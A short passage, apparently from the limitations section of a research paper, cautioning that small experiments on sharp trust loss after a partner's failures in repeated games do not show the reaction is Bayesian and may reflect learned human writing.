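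These experiments are small, with ten runs for each schedule of failures, and the clean record before a failure was never longer than three games. They show that something like a sharp loss of trust can appear in a system with no feelings and a known memory, but not that the reaction is Bayesian. A model trained on human writing may have learned how people describe an unreliable partner, including the mistakes people make in judging one.
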